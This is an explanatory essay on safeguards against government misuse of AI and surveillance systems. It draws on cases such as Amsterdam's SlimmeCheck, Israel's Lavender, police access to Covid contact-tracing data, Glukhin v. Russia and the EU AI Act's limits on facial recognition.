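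A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is used for, so it would be of little use against dissent. Remote disabling would be much more powerful. It could stop a smuggled chip from working, but whoever controlled it could also shut down an AI service that a government's critics relied on, or threaten a company that refused to do surveillance work. This danger is hypothetical. An off switch also couldn't target particular speech as a filter can, because it would stop everything running on the chip.

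Designers could split the power to shut down a chip among several parties. For example, the chip might obey a shutdown order only if three of five parties, such as the manufacturer, a regulator, a court and two foreign governments, had signed it with their own digital keys. One corrupt official or stolen key would then not be enough. Some designs would instead require the chip to receive regular permission to keep running. If all five parties had to give permission, any one of them could switch the chip off by refusing, but if only three had to, it would take three refusals. None of these designs would help if one government could pressure enough of the key holders.

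## Which safeguards have worked?

How a safeguard has held up in practice is better evidence of its strength than its wording is. Police have asked for health data that governments had promised to keep from them, and a state has lost in court and carried on as before. Nobody has yet tried to get round a chip that needs several keys to shut it down, so its strength is still a matter of argument.

### Six systems in six countries

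Sania and colleagues compared AI systems including Moscow's Sfera, the Flock cameras, the vans from which British police scan passing faces, a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam called SlimmeCheck, an Israeli military system called Lavender, and a police platform in Xinjiang that pools data on the Uyghur minority. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea and the contract to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that help a government, for example, to punish people in advance or avoid answering for its actions.

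The researchers expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. Officials relied too heavily on automated decisions, connected many databases and gave civil records to police or soldiers. Regulation had gaps, and staff ignored existing procedures. However, Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, noticed that information control and preemptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly for show were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

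In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected data, but fairly simple rules determined whom police detained. A law that restricts only the most capable AI models would not cover such a system.

Sania and colleagues relied on public sources, mostly in English, and found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock. They also describe Sfera as a payment system, confusing it with Face Pay. The most important limit here is that they looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might prevent it for later research, so their study can show how some safeguards failed but was not designed to find the ones that worked. Of the six systems, officials had formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck. Lavender may no longer be in use, and the other four were still expanding.

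### Twenty seconds per target

Israel's military used Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected militants as targets for bombing. This is a well-documented example of human review under pressure, though in war rather than in the punishment of dissent. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, cites a source who said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

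At that speed, one officer can approve 180 targets an hour. Sania and colleagues give the system's error margin as 10 per cent, which would mean about 18 mistakes an hour. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It calls the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reporting without access to the military's systems. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because staff in a hurry may skip the careful check that a directive requires.

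An agency could show whether its reviewers are checking cases by publishing how long they spend on each one and what share they reject. If reviewers reject almost nothing, either the software is nearly perfect or they are approving its results without checking them. The officer in Modesto who reviewed red-light pictures rejected about a fifth of them.

Search logs have a similar weakness. Sania and colleagues conclude that audits of Flock's logs are ineffective because police enter vague reasons for their searches. They seem right that audits don't prevent misuse, but EFF still found the protest searches afterwards because public records laws let people outside the police read the logs.

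### Why Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck

Amsterdam wanted SlimmeCheck to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could harm applicants even if they eventually received the money. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each application, and the city investigated applications that scored above 0.56.

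The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. By another measure, however, it treated Dutch applicants worse, since 39.6 per cent of its flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

Both results are correct, because the model flagged the two groups at different rates:

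| Applicants | Flagged | Share of flags that were wrong | Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 34.6% | 39.6% | 13.7% |
| Non-Dutch | 53.0% | 33.3% | 17.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. If one group's applications really need investigating more often than the other's, no adjustment can make the model equal on every measure. An agency that chooses its measure after seeing the results may therefore find one that makes the model look fair. Amsterdam chose the last column because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

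The city then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier bias. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one.

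The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024 and describes growing political pressure. A council of welfare recipients had also sharply criticised the project.

The audits worked in that they gave officials a reason to stop, but nobody was trying to get round them. Amsterdam wanted fewer and better investigations, and the model failed by the city's own standard. A government that wants to find protest organisers would welcome an audit showing that its software finds them accurately.

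The audit's way of handling private data could still be useful elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. Outsiders could use the same method to compare how often a system penalises protesters and other people for the same offence. They would have to trust the agency to report the results honestly, and a government with something to hide might alter them. The journalists saw no sign that Amsterdam had done so.

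### When police asked for Covid data

Police in Western Australia, Singapore and Germany obtained data that people had supplied for contact tracing. The three governments had protected the data in different ways, so we can compare how well a promise, a law and a technical barrier work as safeguards.

Western Australia at first relied on a promise to protect check-in records from its SafeWA app. Police used the records in the speedway murder case and refused when the government asked them to stop. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* quotes the premier, Mark McGowan, as saying that the police commissioner considered it lawful to access any information "unless it is expressly unlawful". The government had known about the access since April 2021 but did not tell the public until mid-June, according to The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan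 government battling to rebuild public trust*.

The state then rushed through a law that stopped police from using the records for general criminal investigations. The Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* (2021) prevails over the state's Criminal Investigation Act and any other conflicting state law. Police usually have broad powers to demand evidence, and a privacy rule that does not override those powers may not bind police. By contrast, Sania and colleagues note that the limits in Russia's 2022 law on biometric data do not apply to law enforcement or intelligence work.

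Singapore's TraceTogether recorded which users had been near one another, and the government could link the records to named people. The South China Morning Post reported that, to encourage people to join, the authorities had stressed that they would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, the minister Desmond Tan told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021) cites the same kind of general police power as in Western Australia. Police had used the data once, in a murder case.

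Four days later the government admitted it had been wrong not to mention this. But it kept an exception for serious crime. MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) argued that completely denying police the data would not be in the public interest. By then more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a small device that did the same job, so most users had joined before they knew about police access.

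In February 2021, a law limited police use of Singapore's contact-tracing data to seven categories of offence, including murder, kidnapping, rape and terrorism. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that the limits overrode other laws and that officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. None of the seven categories covers unlawful assembly, although a government could stretch the terrorism category to include it. When Singapore deleted its records three years later, the only ones police kept came from the first case in which they had used the data, a murder. This suggests that they rarely or never needed the data again.

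In Germany, both a strict law and a technical barrier protected contact-tracing records. The Luca app recorded visits to restaurants and events in encrypted form, and unlocking a record required the consent of both the venue and the local health office. The law allowed these records to be used only for contact tracing. In November 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man found with severe head injuries outside a restaurant. They obtained the details of 21 guests anyway and contacted them as possible witnesses.

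The police had simply asked the health office for the data, and it passed them on. In *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz) wrote that prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or disregarded it. The authorities admitted the mistake and promised not to use the data further. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that the app's developers said they routinely refused police requests, and that no similar case was known. The protection may therefore have held many times before, but it failed once the officials who were supposed to refuse a request agreed to it.

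### Data that the server never had

Germany's official Corona-Warn-App left police no comparable records to request, because phones did the matching themselves. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related design, which strongly influenced the one that Apple and Google built into their phones.

In its simplest version, each phone creates a secret number and uses it to calculate a series of codes that look random. It broadcasts one code at a time over Bluetooth, and nearby phones store the codes they receive. If the code changes every 15 minutes, a phone uses 96 codes a day. Nobody without the secret number can tell that two of them came from the same phone. Each day the phone calculates a new secret number from the old one, using a function that is hard to reverse. Someone who learned Tuesday's number could therefore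 work out Wednesday's codes, but not Monday's.

A user who tests positive can upload the secret number from the first day they were probably contagious. Other phones download it, calculate the codes that the infected person's phone broadcast, and check whether they have stored any of those codes. A phone with enough matches warns its owner. The server never receives a record of who met whom, so police who seized it would find a list of random-looking numbers from infected people. The phones and the server delete their data after 14 days.

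This is the strongest protection in any of these cases, because it does not depend on an official refusing a request. But someone who seized two phones could still test whether they had been close to each other in the past two weeks. A network operator could notice a phone uploading its numbers and conclude that the owner was infected, unless the app also sent dummy uploads. Apple and Google gained considerable power over public health policy, since they controlled what the apps could do.

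The design also limits what the system can do. Troncoso and colleagues deliberately left out any way to find places where the virus was spreading or to check whether infected people stayed at home. A government cannot enforce quarantine with a system that does not identify people. Tax offices and agencies that run speed cameras also have to identify people before they can bill them. Such agencies can collect less data, but they have to hold some.

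### What Glukhin won

Nikolay Glukhin won the most important court ruling so far on facial recognition and protest. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

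In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. He could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted that police had used it, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how he had been identified so quickly. If the court had insisted on direct proof, police could defeat almost any such complaint by keeping no records. The court objected to the use of such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester under rules that set hardly any limits, but it did not rule out facial recognition in general.

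The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The court could still judge earlier events, but Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. The ruling did not protect passengers in Moscow, where Sfera kept expanding.

The *Glukhin* judgment may do more outside Russia. Georgia is still a member of the Council of Europe, so lawyers there can cite the judgment when they challenge fines based on camera footage. But even a government that obeys the European Court of Human Rights may not have to act for years. Glukhin waited almost four years for a judgment about a single fine, while a protester in Tbilisi could receive dozens of fines in one spring.

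### The EU's limits on facial recognition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts police use of live facial recognition without anyone having to sue first. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, respond to a terrorist threat or an imminent danger to life, or look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A national law must permit these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

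Attending a banned march is not one of the exceptions. But police can avoid the ban by waiting, because it covers only identification without a "significant delay". EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* cites European Commission guidelines that count a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the scene. Police who film a march on Saturday and search for the faces on Monday are outside the ban, so EDRi's case against Hungary's system depended on police identifying people while they were still marching. EDRi also had to argue that a minor infraction counts as a criminal offence for this purpose, a question no court had decided.

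Searches made later come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These require approval within 48 hours and forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. But police do not need approval to identify a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to an offence. If a government has made attending a march an offence, a photograph of someone there may be enough for this exemption to apply. The rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027.

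Other EU law already applies. Context's *Will Hungary use facial recognition at Pride and is it legal?* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that identifying people at Pride, during the march or afterwards, would violate EU data protection rules. But these laws all have gaps. The AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for national security, and a government may be tempted to describe a protest movement as a national security threat.

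The AI Act is also hard to enforce. It allows fines of up to €35 million for banned uses, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The Commission can take a government to court, but the case over Hungary's 2021 law took almost five years to reach a judgment. Michael Veale, a professor of digital rights, told Context that an order from a Hungarian court would be the most effective remedy. There is no good evidence that the Act is why Hungarian police did not proceed against people at Budapest Pride in 2025.

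### Deletion dates and copies

No future government can search data that an agency has actually deleted. A shorter deadline for deletion can also help against the present government. If police decide ten days after a rally to look for cars that were parked nearby, they can find the pictures in a camera network that stores them for 30 days, but not in one that deletes them after seven. The deadline doesn't stop an officer from searching on the night of the rally or saving a copy.

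Singapore's law let a minister decide when contact tracing would end, and the minister ended it on 5 January 2024, eight months after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over. By 1 February the government had deleted the data and dismantled the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Police will keep the records from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction many years later. That is a fair reason, but the exception shows that data can remain despite a deletion rule once another agency has a copy.

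Automatic deletion, as on the phones that wiped their codes after 14 days, is safer than waiting for an official to decide that a crisis is over. It is also safer than relying on powers to expire, since legislators can extend them. The EU's temporary rules on scanning private messages were originally due to end in August 2024 and now run until April 2028.

Outsiders also need some way to check that data has been deleted. Singapore announced that it had deleted its data, while the Chinese city of Wuxi had an auditor and a notary watch the deletion. Neither method can rule out an undisclosed copy.

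### How independent are the people who must agree?

Requiring several people to approve a search or penalty helps only if they judge it separately. Suppose each of three officials would approve one improper request in five. If they decide independently, all three will approve only one in 125. If the second and third simply trust the first, all three will approve one in five, the same share as one official alone. The Mainz health office seems to have trusted the police in this way.

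Approvers are more likely to be independent if they have different employers and see the evidence for themselves. They must also be able to refuse without risking their jobs. Tokson proposes two such outside checks for American police. Judges would oversee AI camera networks, and police could search past footage only after someone had reported a crime, and only for places or people clearly connected with it. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police, or reject a use entirely.

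Under the first proposal, police could not identify everyone at a lawful rally, because nobody would have reported a crime. The proposal would protect protesters less well at a rally where one person broke a window, unless judges read "clearly connected" strictly. The boards might not protect protesters because they would answer to local communities, and most people in a town may dislike the protesters as much as the police do.

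Governments can also remove an approver, as Hungary did when it let police bypass the two forensic experts for minor offences. A company that refuses to supply an AI model acts as an approver too, but only until the agency finds another supplier.

### Five questions to ask about a system

These cases suggest five questions to ask before a government builds or extends an enforcement system. The table applies them to a health pass run from a central database, like Henan's, and to a hypothetical speed camera that immediately deletes its pictures of drivers who weren't speeding.

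| Question | Central health pass | Speed camera that deletes non-offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the target list? | Anyone able to edit the records, or their superior | Whoever controls the camera's software |
| How many people must agree? | Perhaps only one | One to change the software, but several to issue a fine |
| How fast can it act? | Within minutes, on thousands of people | Days or weeks for each fine |
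| Who would notice? | The people affected, who may be unable to prove it | A driver who gets a fine, but perhaps nobody if the camera only watches |
| Can the penalty be undone? | The code can, but not the missed journey or protest | Mostly, by refunding the fine and removing the points |

The health pass does badly on almost every question, and its speed makes the other problems worse. An appeal that takes a day is reasonable for someone with a false test result, but it comes too late for someone who planned to attend a demonstration that afternoon.

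A different design could remove much of the danger. A clinic could give each person a digitally signed certificate that venues check without contacting a central database. The EU's Covid certificates worked largely in this way. Officials could not then turn a thousand certificates red on the morning of a protest. But to cancel forged certificates, they have to send venues a list of the ones to reject, and whoever controls that list regains part of the power. An independent body could limit the risk by approving each addition to the list and publishing the total.

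The speed camera does much better, mainly because it keeps so little data. If the police become interested in a rally a week after it happened, the camera has no record of the law-abiding drivers who went. Its weakest point is the software. Someone could secretly load a list of number plates or switch off the deletion, and the fines would still go out as usual.

An inspector could catch the second change without reading any code. If the camera detected 40 speeding cars on Tuesday but kept pictures of 9,000 cars, someone has changed what it does. A secret list that matched only a few cars would be harder to find this way, so the inspector would also need to drive past with a listed number plate or see the list itself.
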